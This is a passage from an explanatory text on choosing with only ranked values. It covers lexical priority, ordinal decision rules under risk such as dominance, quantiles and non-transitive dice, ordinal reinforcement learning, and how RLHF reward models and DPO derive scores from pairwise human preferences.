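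A layered order is less demanding than a full ranking because several values can share a level. Badea (2021), in *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS*, presents a system that picks the preferred action once someone has supplied such a structure of values. It can also find which structures would lead to a desired choice in a dilemma. Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, explain that the layers mark differences in kind between values. They argue that people can always interpret a rule in unintended ways, and that ordering the values helps make the designer's meaning more precise. They also suggest ranking an agent's moral goals above its practical ones, so that the practical goals never override the moral ones.

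With a few grades and no uncertainty, a single number can represent lexical priority. If two values each have grades from 0 to 4, we can multiply the first grade by 5 and add the second. One step on the first value is worth 5, more than the 4 points available on the second. This method fails under uncertainty. A 10% chance of gaining one step on the first value is worth only 0.5, so the program would give it up for one step on the second, which strict priority forbids. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a condition under which no single reward can represent an agent's preferences, so the agent needs a list of utilities in priority order. It also proves that such an agent can have one fixed policy that is best from every starting point.

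### When a tiny gain outweighs a huge loss

The usual objection to lexical priority is that a trivial gain on a higher value outweighs any loss on a lower one. Applied literally, it would require the Asimov robot to destroy itself to keep a person one centimetre further from a hazard that is already ten metres away. If designers measure the top value finely enough, exact ties almost never happen, so the lower values almost never affect the choice.

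One approach is to treat small differences as ties. For example, a program might put safety before speed but ignore any difference in safety of 1 or less.

| Plan | Safety | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 3 |

A and B tie on safety, so B wins on speed. For the same reason, C beats B. But A is 2 safer than C, so A beats C, and the preferences form a cycle like the stamp collector's. The program could avoid this cycle by comparing all three plans at once. It would keep those within 1 of the safest, which are A and B, and pick the faster one, B. But if A then became unavailable, it would switch from B to C, although nothing about B or C had changed.

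Fixed grades prevent the cycle, because having the same grade is transitive. If 6 and 7 count as "safe" and 5 doesn't, B beats A and both beat C. But this brings back the problem with pass marks, because a rise from 5 to 6 outweighs any loss of speed, while a rise from 6 to 7 has no effect on the choice.

Another approach is to set a minimum for each value instead of ranking the values. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) describes an agent that accepts an outcome only if it meets the agent's minimum grade on every value. Suppose an agent requires at least 1 for privacy and 2 for law enforcement. With privacy listed first, it accepts (2, 2), (3, 2) and (1, 3) but rejects (2, 1). This method is fully ordinal because it uses only the order of the grades and minimums.

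Gains above the minimum don't matter, so a tiny gain can't justify a huge loss. But an outcome fails if it falls just short on one value, however good it is otherwise, and sometimes no outcome will pass. If several pass, the agent needs another way to choose between them, which Wyner and colleagues leave for later work. They also use a question mark where a grade is irrelevant or can't be determined, and the outcome then always passes on that value. This makes sense if privacy has nothing to do with the outcome, but not if nobody knows how the outcome would affect privacy.

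GenEth's clauses compromise by giving a duty priority only within limits. The care robot, for example, puts avoiding harm first only while the loss on doing good is 2 or less. Liao and colleagues say that the duties have no fixed hierarchy, and that the rule determines which matters most in each situation. But ethicists have to judge enough cases to show where each limit should be.

Defenders of lexical priority can also accept its consequences for just two or three values that they think nobody should trade away, which is easier to defend than a complete ranking. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025), which ranks goals in a task unrelated to ethics, had a natural order for only two of its four goals, so the researchers ran their experiments with two different orders.

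### Learning which values matter most

Several recent projects try to learn the importance of values from people's choices. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) used data from 388 people in Switzerland, who each chose between two train routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between trains. The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices, namely saving time, saving money and comfort.

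Their program learned how well each route served each value. It also sorted the travellers into groups and learned separate weights for each group. With one group, it matched 80.7% of the average person's choices and put almost all the weight on comfort. With three groups, it matched 84.5%.

| Group | Average number of people | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
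| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 |

The program had no data on why people were travelling, but the groups were related to their reasons. Business travellers made up 23% of the time group but 9% of the whole sample, and shoppers made up 16% of the cost group but 8% of the whole sample. This suggests the groups reflect real differences between people.

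The weight on comfort is harder to interpret. The researchers counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of pairs where these two criteria conflicted, the program could rank either route as more comfortable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that the single-group version set these rankings to fit choices that may have had nothing to do with comfort.

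Reading any of these weights as a ranking of values is also problematic. The researchers define each value as an order over routes, which doesn't specify how large the differences between routes are. Doubling every comfort score and halving the weight on comfort relative to the others would leave the program's predictions unchanged. A weight of 0.92 therefore shows how important comfort is only if the units for comfort, time and cost are comparable. Even a weight that high doesn't give comfort lexical priority, because a large enough saving in time or cost can still outweigh a small loss of comfort.

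Later work keeps the same basic structure. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first learns from comparisons what each value means, then learns how each agent combines the values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this approach to whole sequences of actions. It defines a person's value system as a ranking but represents it with weights, so it too allows every value to be traded against the others.

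People's moral choices seem to fit such trade-offs better than strict priority. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared 289 people's choices about which patient should receive a kidney with those of language models. It used rankings of patients because exact utilities were hard to infer. The models agreed with people about the top two and bottom two patients. But Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose a patient who rarely drank over one who drank often, whatever the patients' age or health, as if drinking had lexical priority. People's choices depended more on the other facts about the patients.

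A person can also look as if they follow a strict priority when they don't. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that people hold many values but may not bring all of them to mind for a single judgement, especially when little depends on the answer. Someone who thinks only of safety in a quick comparison will choose the safer option however much worse it is in other ways. A program trained on such answers could learn a stricter priority for safety than the person would accept after thinking about it.

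## How can an agent choose under risk when outcomes are only ranked?

Suppose a doctor can give a patient one of two treatments. The risky one brings full recovery with probability 0.6 and makes the patient worse with probability 0.4. The safe one is certain to bring a slow recovery. Two sets of utilities can rank these three outcomes the same way and give them the same signs, but favour different treatments.

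| Utilities (full, slow, no change, worse) | Risky treatment | Safe treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First set: 10, 1, 0, −1 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−1) = 5.6 | 1 |
| Second set: 10, 9, 0, −100 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34 | 9 |

A doctor who knows only the ranking and the baseline therefore can't choose by expected utility. The patient could supply the missing amounts by ranking lotteries, but an agent may have to act before anyone has asked the patient to do so. Several rules need only the ranking and the probabilities, but they lead to different choices in this case.

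| What the rule compares | Risky treatment | Safe treatment | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The chance of reaching each level (stochastic dominance) | Ahead on full recovery | Ahead on the two levels below it | None |
| The worst possible outcome | Getting worse | Slow recovery | Safe |
| The median outcome | Full recovery | Slow recovery | Risky |
| The chance of beating "no change" | 0.6 | 1 | Safe |
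| The chance of turning out better than the other treatment | 0.6 | 0.4 | Risky |

### Stochastic dominance

One option first-order stochastically dominates another if, for every level of the ranking, it has at least as high a chance of an outcome at that level or higher, and for at least one level it has a higher chance. For example, a treatment with a 0.6 chance of full recovery and a 0.4 chance of slow recovery would dominate both of the doctor's treatments.

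Dominance agrees with every utility function that fits the ranking. To see why, think of the ranking as a staircase. The utility of an outcome is the utility of the bottom stair plus the height of each step up to that outcome, so

Expected utility = u(worst) + Σ (height of step) × (chance of getting at least that far up)

A ranking gives the order of the outcomes' utilities but not the size of the gaps between them. If one option has at least as high a chance as another of producing each outcome or a better one, its expected utility is at least as high, whatever the gaps are. But if its chance is lower for even one outcome, its expected utility will be lower whenever the gap just below that outcome is large enough relative to the others.

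The doctor's risky treatment has a 0.6 chance of reaching each of the top three stairs. The safe treatment is certain to reach "no change" and "slow recovery" but can't reach "full recovery", so neither dominates. By the formula, the risky treatment has the higher expected utility if the gain from slow to full recovery is more than two thirds of the loss from slow recovery to getting worse. The gain is 9 and the loss is 2 in the first set of utilities, while in the second they are 1 and 109. The doctor could therefore choose by roughly comparing these two differences, without a full set of utilities.

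### The worst case, the median and other quantiles

The worst-case rule ranks options by their worst possible outcomes. Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (2013), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, credit Abraham Wald with suggesting it for decisions made in ignorance. The rule ranks the safe treatment higher here, but would still do so if the risky one had only a one-in-a-million chance of making the patient worse.

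The median uses some of the information about probability. If we line up 100 patients who take the risky treatment from worst outcome to best, the first 40 are worse and the other 60 have fully recovered, so the median, the outcome in the middle of the line, is full recovery. Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, describe the median as the ordinal counterpart of the mean. The median is one of many quantiles; the 0.10 quantile, for instance, is the outcome a tenth of the way along the line. *Quantile Markov Decision Process* (2017) suggests that a physician might use that quantile for a risk-averse patient, because the patient has at least a 90% chance of doing that well or better.

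The ranking doesn't determine which quantile the doctor should use, but the choice of treatment can depend on it. The risky treatment's quantiles are "getting worse" below 0.4 and "full recovery" above it, so a doctor who uses the 0.39 quantile will give the safe treatment, and one who uses the 0.41 quantile will give the risky one. A quantile also doesn't reflect how good or bad the outcomes on either side of it are. The risky treatment would have the same median if the 40 patients in 100 who get worse died instead.

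### Beating a baseline

The doctor could instead choose the option most likely to turn out better than "no change". This rule needs only a coarse judgement of whether each outcome is better than that baseline.

The rule is a special case of expected utility. Suppose every outcome above the baseline has a utility of 1 and every other outcome has a utility of 0. The expected utility of an option is then 1 × (chance of beating the baseline) + 0 × (chance of not beating it), which equals the chance of beating the baseline. Utility changes only at the baseline, so the sizes of gains and losses make no difference. For example, a slow recovery counts as much as a full one, and getting worse counts the same as not changing.

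This can lead to strange choices. Suppose one treatment brings slow recovery with probability 0.61 and otherwise makes the patient worse, while another brings full recovery with probability 0.6 and otherwise changes nothing. The first has the better chance of beating "no change", although the second has a much higher expected utility under both sets of numbers. The step also moves with the baseline, so if a treatment has to beat "slow recovery", the doctor's risky treatment has a 0.6 chance of doing so and the safe one has none.

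A random baseline can have more than one step. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, showed that if a person's preferences fit expected utility, we can describe the same preferences with a random benchmark that is independent of the options. After we rescale the utilities to run from 0 to 1, the expected utility of an option equals its chance of doing at least as well as the benchmark. These are the benchmarks for the patient's two sets of utilities:

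| Benchmark outcome | Probability, first set | Probability, second set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 1/11 | 100/110 |
| Slow recovery | 1/11 | 9/110 |
| Full recovery | 9/11 | 1/110 |

The probability of each outcome in a benchmark is the difference in value between that outcome and the one ranked just below it, divided by the difference between the best and worst outcomes. The risky treatment has a 0.6 chance of at least matching either benchmark, because full recovery always does and getting worse never does. The safe treatment falls short only when the benchmark is full recovery, so its chance of at least matching is 2/11 (about 0.18) with the first benchmark and 109/110 (about 0.99) with the second.

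Each comparison with the benchmark uses only the ranking, but the benchmark's probabilities still contain the amounts. Castagnoli and Li Calzi call the result "a cardinal measure of an ordinal assessment". They suggest that the benchmark might represent someone who wants to reach a threshold but isn't sure which one is right. They also admit that none of their interpretations fully convinces them.

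### Win rates against a fixed opponent

Developers of language models often use a similar measure, counting how often a judge prefers their model's response to a fixed opponent's response to the same prompt. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that only a win rate of this kind satisfies two conditions on how models are scored. First, when there is one prompt and each model has one response, the score must rise with the chance that the judge prefers the model's response. Second, each comparison must count in proportion to how often its prompt and responses occur. The conditions still allow developers to transform the judge's preference probabilities before averaging them, as long as the probabilities keep their order.

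The opponent can be the reference model, which is the model before preference training. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) points out that developers can estimate this win rate without assuming the Bradley-Terry model.

If the judge always prefers the higher-ranked response, the opponent works as a random benchmark for each prompt, and the utility of a response is the share of the opponent's responses that it beats. The opponent therefore determines how much utility a response gains from a higher rank. Against an opponent that nearly always writes mediocre answers, most of the utility comes from being slightly better than mediocre, and the difference between a good answer and an excellent one hardly matters. If the opponent always gives the same answer, utility depends only on whether a response beats that answer. Averaging over many prompts also lets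 wins on some prompts offset losses on others.

Zhang and Ranganath prove that the choice of opponent doesn't matter if the judgements fit the Bradley-Terry model. In that case, the model with the highest win rate against one opponent also has the highest win rate against every other. The proof assumes that nothing in training prevents the model from always giving the best response. The doctor can't always produce the best outcome, because no treatment guarantees a full recovery.

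### "More likely to turn out better" can run in a circle

Without a fixed baseline, the doctor could compare the treatments directly and give the one that is more likely to turn out better. The risky treatment turns out better whenever it works, which has a probability of 0.6. With two options, this rule always gives an answer or a tie, but with three it can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

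Suppose there are nine possible outcomes, numbered from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and three treatments. Each treatment leads to one of three equally likely outcomes, independently of the other treatments.

| Treatment | Possible outcomes | Compared with the next treatment, it wins when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 2 or 4 meets 1, or 9 meets anything (5 of 9 pairs) |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 6 meets 3 or 5, or 8 meets anything (5 of 9 pairs) |
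| C | 3, 5, 7 | 3 meets 2, or 5 or 7 meets 2 or 4 (5 of 9 pairs) |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Dice numbered this way are called non-transitive. A doctor who follows the rule has the same cyclic preferences as the stamp collector, even though the ranking of the nine outcomes is consistent.

The winning probabilities in such a circle can be higher than this. *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (Vuksanovic and Hildebrand, 2020) reports that three independent options can each beat the next with a probability of up to (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The limit is 2/3 for four options, which a set of dice by Bradley Efron reaches, and it approaches 3/4 as the number of options grows. *Cycles and Symmetries of Non-Transitive Dice with Minimal and Uniform Winning Advantages* (2026) reports a proof that sets of three dice can have any fraction between 1/2 and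 0.618 as their winning probability.

A fixed benchmark prevents the cycle because it gives each option a single number, the chance of at least matching the benchmark. If the benchmark is a random whole number from 1 to 9, for example, that chance is 5/9 for all three treatments, so they tie. Other benchmarks can break the tie, but they can't create a cycle.

The circle can appear even when every treatment offers the same chances. In *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, Fargier and Perny (2013) give an example with three equally likely states of the world, which in the patient's case could be three possible causes of the illness.

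| Treatment | Cause 1 | Cause 2 | Cause 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F | Full recovery | Slow recovery | No change |
| G | Slow recovery | No change | Full recovery |
| H | No change | Full recovery | Slow recovery |

F does better than G for two of the three causes, G does better than H for two, and H does better than F for two. Yet each treatment has a one-third chance of each outcome, so a patient who cares only about the outcome has no reason to prefer one to another. This is Condorcet's voting paradox with causes in place of voters.

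### Qualitative decision theory

In the 1990s, Didier Dubois, Henri Prade and colleagues studied agents that can rank outcomes by value and events by likelihood but have neither utilities nor probabilities. Dubois, Fargier and Prade (2013), in *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty*, start from a rule that seems natural. Under it, option f is at least as good as option g if "f does at least as well as g" is at least as likely as "g does at least as well as f". This is the "more likely to turn out better" rule without the numbers. They show that it can produce a cycle of preferences if the agent ranks events as probabilities would.

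Fargier and Perny show that the natural rule is the only one that satisfies their main axiom, Qualitative Independence, together with a few milder conditions. The axiom requires a preference between two options to depend only on which of them does better in each state, not on how much better it does or what other options would have given.

They then require strict preference to be transitive, which rules out cycles, and assume at least three levels of outcome. It follows that one group of states outweighs all the others. The agent prefers any option that does better in every state of the group. If each of two options does better in some state of the group, the agent has no strict preference between them.

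The doctor considers two states, one where the risky treatment would work and one where it would fail. If both are in the group, the doctor has no preference. If only the state where it would work is in the group, the doctor gives the risky treatment, however terrible failure would be. Dubois and colleagues conclude that the method is either "very little decisive" or leads to very risky decisions, although its principles look sound.

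Fargier and Perny also prove that when preferences are complete and fully transitive, the states form a strict hierarchy, like values under lexical priority. The agent chooses whatever is best in the most plausible state and uses the next state only to break ties. It can't treat two states as equally plausible unless it considers both impossible.

One way to escape these results is to put values and likelihoods on the same scale. Possibility theory grades each outcome from impossible (0) to fully plausible (1), and several outcomes can be fully plausible at once. Dubois and Prade's pessimistic rule uses these grades to soften the worst-case rule:

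Value of an option = the lowest, over its outcomes, of max(1 − plausibility, value of the outcome)

The less plausible a terrible outcome is, therefore, the less it can lower the score. There is also an optimistic rule, which *A Possibilistic Model for Qualitative Sequential Decision Problems under Uncertainty* (2013) describes as an extension of judging each option by its best possible outcome.

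The numbers on the shared scale show only order, but the rule still uses more information than the two separate rankings contain. Suppose that, with the risky treatment, full recovery is fully plausible and getting worse has a plausibility of 0.5. The values below come from a similar example by Fargier and Perny.

| Values (full, slow, no change, worse) | Risky treatment | Safe treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
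| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Both rows rank the outcomes in the same order, but the choice reverses because the values in the first row are all below 0.5 and those in the second are all above it. To use the rule, the doctor has to say whether the value of a slow recovery is higher or lower than the doctor's certainty that the patient won't get worse (1 minus the plausibility of getting worse). People may find that no easier than giving amounts.

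Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin put these rules into a more general form based on a median. For an option with two possible outcomes, they take the middle of three grades: the value of the better outcome, the value of the worse one, and the agent's confidence in getting the better one. In their example, a driver choosing a route to a meeting considers one that might have a traffic jam. The driver values the route as if it were clear when confident enough that it is, and as if it were jammed when not confident at all. In between, the route's value is the driver's degree of confidence.

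This general rule breaks the sure-thing principle, Savage's version of the independence condition. The principle says that results two options have in common should not affect which option is better. The median is also insensitive to some changes. Suppose the prize in a lottery changes from a seaside trip to a slightly less attractive mountain trip. A person who follows the rule either doesn't mind the change or values the lottery ticket as highly as the mountain trip. Someone who maximises expected utility would mind the change and would still prefer the mountain trip to the ticket.

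The pessimistic rule can also be too cautious. *A Qualitative Linear Utility Theory for Spohn's Theory of Epistemic Beliefs* (2013) objects to one of Dubois and Prade's axioms because it makes a sure loss of $1,000 at least as good as a lottery in which losing $1,000 and winning $1,000,000 are equally possible. Giang and Shenoy (2013), in *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory*, replace the axioms that build in caution or optimism with one that ranks a set of standard lotteries, and cover both attitudes in a single system. The agent's attitude to risk then has to come from how it ranks those lotteries.

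*Qualitative decision rules under uncertainty*, a survey by Dubois and Fargier, identifies three faults in the field's rules. Some leave too many options unranked, some are too adventurous because they focus on the most plausible states, and some can't tell options apart because their scale of values is too coarse.

Fargier and Perny suggest giving up Qualitative Independence and comparing options with a reference point. An agent could prefer whichever option is more likely to reach a certain level, which is a qualitative version of beating a baseline. It could also require the preferred option to be at least as likely as the other to reach every level, which is a qualitative version of stochastic dominance. Neither rule can produce a cycle, but the second often leaves two options unranked, as it does for the doctor.

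### Decisions in sequence

The standard model of an agent making a series of choices is a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to a new state with some probability and brings a numerical reward. The agent tries to maximise the expected total reward. If the rewards are only grades, such as "slow recovery" and "full recovery", they can't be meaningfully added, so there is no total to maximise.

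*Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019) replaces the total with an estimate of how often each grade follows an action. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) looks for the "Borda winner", the action that does best on average in comparisons with the others. This avoids cycles within a fixed set of actions, but the result depends on which actions are in the set. For example, the three treatments described above (A, B and C) tie, but if A becomes unavailable, B beats C.

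Gilbert and colleagues rank whole histories, from the first state to the last, and look for the policy whose outcome at a chosen quantile ranks highest. Their algorithm picks a level near the middle of the ranking and finds the policy with the highest chance of ending above it. If that chance is high enough for the chosen quantile, the algorithm tries a higher level, and otherwise a lower one. With 1,000 levels, it needs about ten rounds. The level is fixed within each round, so maximising the chance of beating it is the same as maximising the expected value of a utility function with a single step at that level. The agent also has to remember how well it has done so far, because the best action can depend on how much more it needs to reach the level.

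A quantile rule can also lead an agent to abandon its own plan. Suppose a first drug has a 0.3 chance of full recovery. If it fails, the doctor can choose a certain slow recovery or try a second drug, which has a 0.4 chance of full recovery and otherwise makes the patient worse. At the start, planning to try the second drug if the first fails gives a 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58 chance of full recovery, so the median outcome is full recovery. Planning to choose the slow recovery instead has a median outcome of slow recovery, so the median rule favours trying the second drug. But once the first drug has failed, the median outcome of the second is that the patient gets worse, so the same rule now favours the slow recovery.

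An agent that maximises expected utility doesn't have this problem. Gilbert and colleagues describe three options for an agent that uses quantiles: choose afresh at every step, stick to the original plan, or look for a compromise. They have the agent stick to its plan, because choosing afresh can lead to a sequence of actions that is worse than another it could have taken. But in the example, sticking to the plan means giving the second drug to a patient whom it will probably make worse.

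*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) trains agents from comparisons alone. The agent attempts a task several times from the same state, and at various points the method compares what happened from then on in each pair of attempts. An action gets +1 for every attempt it beats, −1 for every attempt it loses to and 0 for a tie, and its credit is the average. Changing the scale of outcomes doesn't change the credit as long as their order stays the same.

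The best policy is stable under this training when actions have predictable results. Otherwise, the training favours actions that win more often, even if their average result is worse. In one of Yu's examples, one action always scores 0, and another scores 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. Training moves towards the second action because it wins 90% of the time, although its average score is −1.1.

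An agent trained on numerical rewards can still choose the action with the lower average reward. GRPO, a training method that rescales rewards by their spread within each group of attempts, did so in all 20 of Yu's test runs. In experiments across six environments, learning from comparisons did about as well as learning from numerical scores given at the same points in the task. But on a simulated running robot, it did worse than PPO, a standard method that uses the numerical rewards.

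## How does a system learn values from comparisons?

Each task in Yu's experiments had a built-in score, so a program could determine which of two attempts went better. A request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish has no such score, so developers ask people which of two poems is better. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert explains that developers use preferences when there is no right answer to check. People can also reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves.

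In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a labeller sees a prompt and two responses and picks the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a number. They then train the language model to write responses that get high numbers. Each choice is ordinal, meaning that it records which response the labeller preferred but not by how much, so the numbers must contain information that the labellers never stated.

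### From choices to scores

A reward model is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the chance that a labeller picks A is

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ) turns the gap between the scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a larger gap gives a probability closer to 100%. To fit the scores, developers make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of this loss over all comparisons:

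Loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, and 75 out of 100 labellers prefer answer A to answer B. If A's score is higher than B's by d, the average loss is −0.75 × ln σ(d) − 0.25 × ln σ(−d), where σ is the logistic function. The loss is 0.69 when d is 0, 0.56 when d is 1.10, and 0.80 when d is 3. It is higher at 3 because a gap that large makes the 25 choices of B very improbable. The loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.75, which means d is ln 3, or about 1.10.

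In the same way, the gap between B and C is ln 9, or about 2.20. If we set C's score to 0, then B scores 2.20 and A scores 3.30. These scores predict that 27 out of 28 labellers, or about 96%, would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared those two.

That prediction can be wrong. If only 80% of labellers preferred A to C, no set of scores would fit all three percentages exactly. The Bradley-Terry model also can't represent a cycle. If 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, the best fit gives all three answers the same score.

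As with the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, the zero is arbitrary, so we could have set C's score to 100. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the added constant can even differ for every prompt. If labellers only compared responses to the same prompt, a score of 3 for a poem and 2 for a medical answer doesn't mean that the poem is the better response. Some developers shift the scores to average zero, and a positive score then means "better than the average response".

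### Where the amounts come from

The gap of 2.20 between B and C is twice the gap of 1.10 between A and B. This apparently cardinal information comes from how often people chose each answer and an assumption about why they don't all choose the same one. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that random noise with a logistic distribution affects each choice. The Thurstonian model, which Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models' choices, assumes a normal distribution instead. The table shows the gap each model infers, as a multiple of the gap it infers when 75% of people choose one answer over the other.

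| Share who choose the better response | Bradley-Terry gap | Thurstonian gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 99.9% | 6.3 | 4.6 |

The two models nearly agree when up to 90% of choices favour one option, but differ a lot when the choice is almost unanimous. Finding out which model is right in near-unanimous cases would take a huge number of comparisons, because the minority choice is so rare.

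If everyone chooses the same response, no finite gap between the scores minimizes the loss, because a larger gap always lowers it a little more. If two answers are identical except for a typo in one, every careful labeller will choose the clean one, so fitting the model will push their scores far apart even though the typo hardly matters. How often people make a choice shows how reliably they make it, which can differ from how much they care. A later section covers evidence of this difference.

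The lottery method finds how much better one option is than another by asking someone with consistent preferences for many more comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model infers this from labellers' disagreements and mistakes. If there were none, their choices would reveal only a ranking.

Developers rarely know how often people would choose one response over another, because a response in a reward model's training data usually appears in only one comparison. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots. The Arena collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots, so each chatbot took part in over 26,000 on average.

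The reward model therefore has to combine evidence from similar responses. If careful answers about medicines beat careless ones in three quarters of the comparisons, a new careful answer will score about 1.10 above a new careless one. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the gaps between a neural network's scores approach the true gaps. Their proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct and that true scores change smoothly with the content of a response. The guarantee gets weaker as choices become more one-sided, so Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses of similar quality.

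The time a labeller takes to choose can also indicate how strong a preference is, because people tend to choose faster when they have a stronger preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses these times to train a reward model. If a labeller picks A over B in 1.2 seconds and C over D in 2.3 seconds, the model is trained to put a larger gap between A and B than between C and D. The method compares times only within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one labeller, because some people are generally slower than others.

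The method uses only the order of the response times, so it learns from a ranking of the gaps in utility between options. Under reasonable assumptions, this ranking determines the utilities except for their unit and zero, as choices between lotteries do. In tests with simulated choices and response times, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as the Bradley-Terry model to do equally well. With real labellers, a slow answer could also be due to a long text or an interruption.

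### How RLHF uses the scores

Once developers have a reward model, they could train the language model simply to get the highest possible score. But a reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those it was trained on, and a language model could drift towards strange text that happens to score well. It could also end up giving the same high-scoring answer every time. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model (the model before preference training):

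Objective = average score − β × (divergence from the reference model)

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Izumo also used to measure information loss. β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible model for this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(score / β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model gives answer A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%. With β = 1, the multipliers are 27 for A, 9 for B and 1 for C. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives 2.7, 2.7 and 0.6, which add up to 6.

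| Answer | Score | Reference model | Trained model, β = 1 | Trained model, β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3.30 | 10% | 45% | 75% |
| B | 2.20 | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| C | 0 | 60% | 10% | Under 1% |

Adding 100 to every score would multiply all three results by the same factor, which the rescaling removes, so the missing constant doesn't matter here.

A real language model can generate too many responses for anyone to do this calculation, so developers have instead used reinforcement learning, often with PPO. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This process takes a lot of computing power and can be unstable.

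### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), runs the calculation above backwards. If we know how training changed the probability of each response, we can work out which scores would have caused that change:

Score = β × ln(new probability / reference probability) + a constant for the prompt

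In the example with β = 1, answer A's probability rose from 10% to 45%, a factor of 4.5, while B's rose by a factor of 1.5. The first factor is three times the second, so the gap between the two answers' scores is ln 3, or 1.10. The constant would be too hard to calculate, but it is the same for both answers, so it cancels out when we subtract one score from the other.

Developers can therefore put these implied scores straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

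Loss = −ln σ(β × ln(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β × ln(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)))

Here π is the probability of a response under the model in training, and π_ref is its probability under the reference model. Each training step makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The step is larger when the implied scores rank the rejected response higher. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's writing could become incoherent.

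The DPO experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. DPO was better than RLHF with PPO at controlling the sentiment of a text, and as good or better at summarising and answering single questions.

DPO avoids the reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions. If labellers unanimously prefer one response, the loss keeps falling as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β. Most pairs get only one label, so most look unanimous. The probabilities stay reasonable because other, similar comparisons influence them and because developers stop training at some point.

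### Do the exact scores matter?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs "order consistency", which means that it ranks responses in the same order as the true scores. The gaps between its scores don't have to be accurate. Suppose a chatbot writes 500 answers to a question and shows the user the one with the highest score. Any scores that put the answers in the right order will lead to the same choice.

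This allows a simpler reward model, which takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, without seeing the other response. Any standard classifier can do this, and its output serves as the score. A mediocre response can win against a terrible one, but if all the opponents come from the same language model answering the same prompt, a better response still has a higher chance of winning. The score then works like a win rate against a fixed opponent, and depends on the choice of opponent in the same way.

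Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They varied how many comparisons were available and how many were wrong. They used existing reward models as the labellers, so they knew the "true" score of every response. They tested each new reward model by having it pick the best of 500 responses.

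The classifiers generally picked better responses, and their lead held as the number of comparisons grew from 5,000 to 40,000. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but its performance fell more as the error rate rose towards 38%. Both approaches improved when the labeller compared responses to different prompts, especially when responses to the same prompt were very similar. A simulated labeller can make such comparisons easily, but people may find it harder to judge, for example, whether a poem is better than an answer about medicines.

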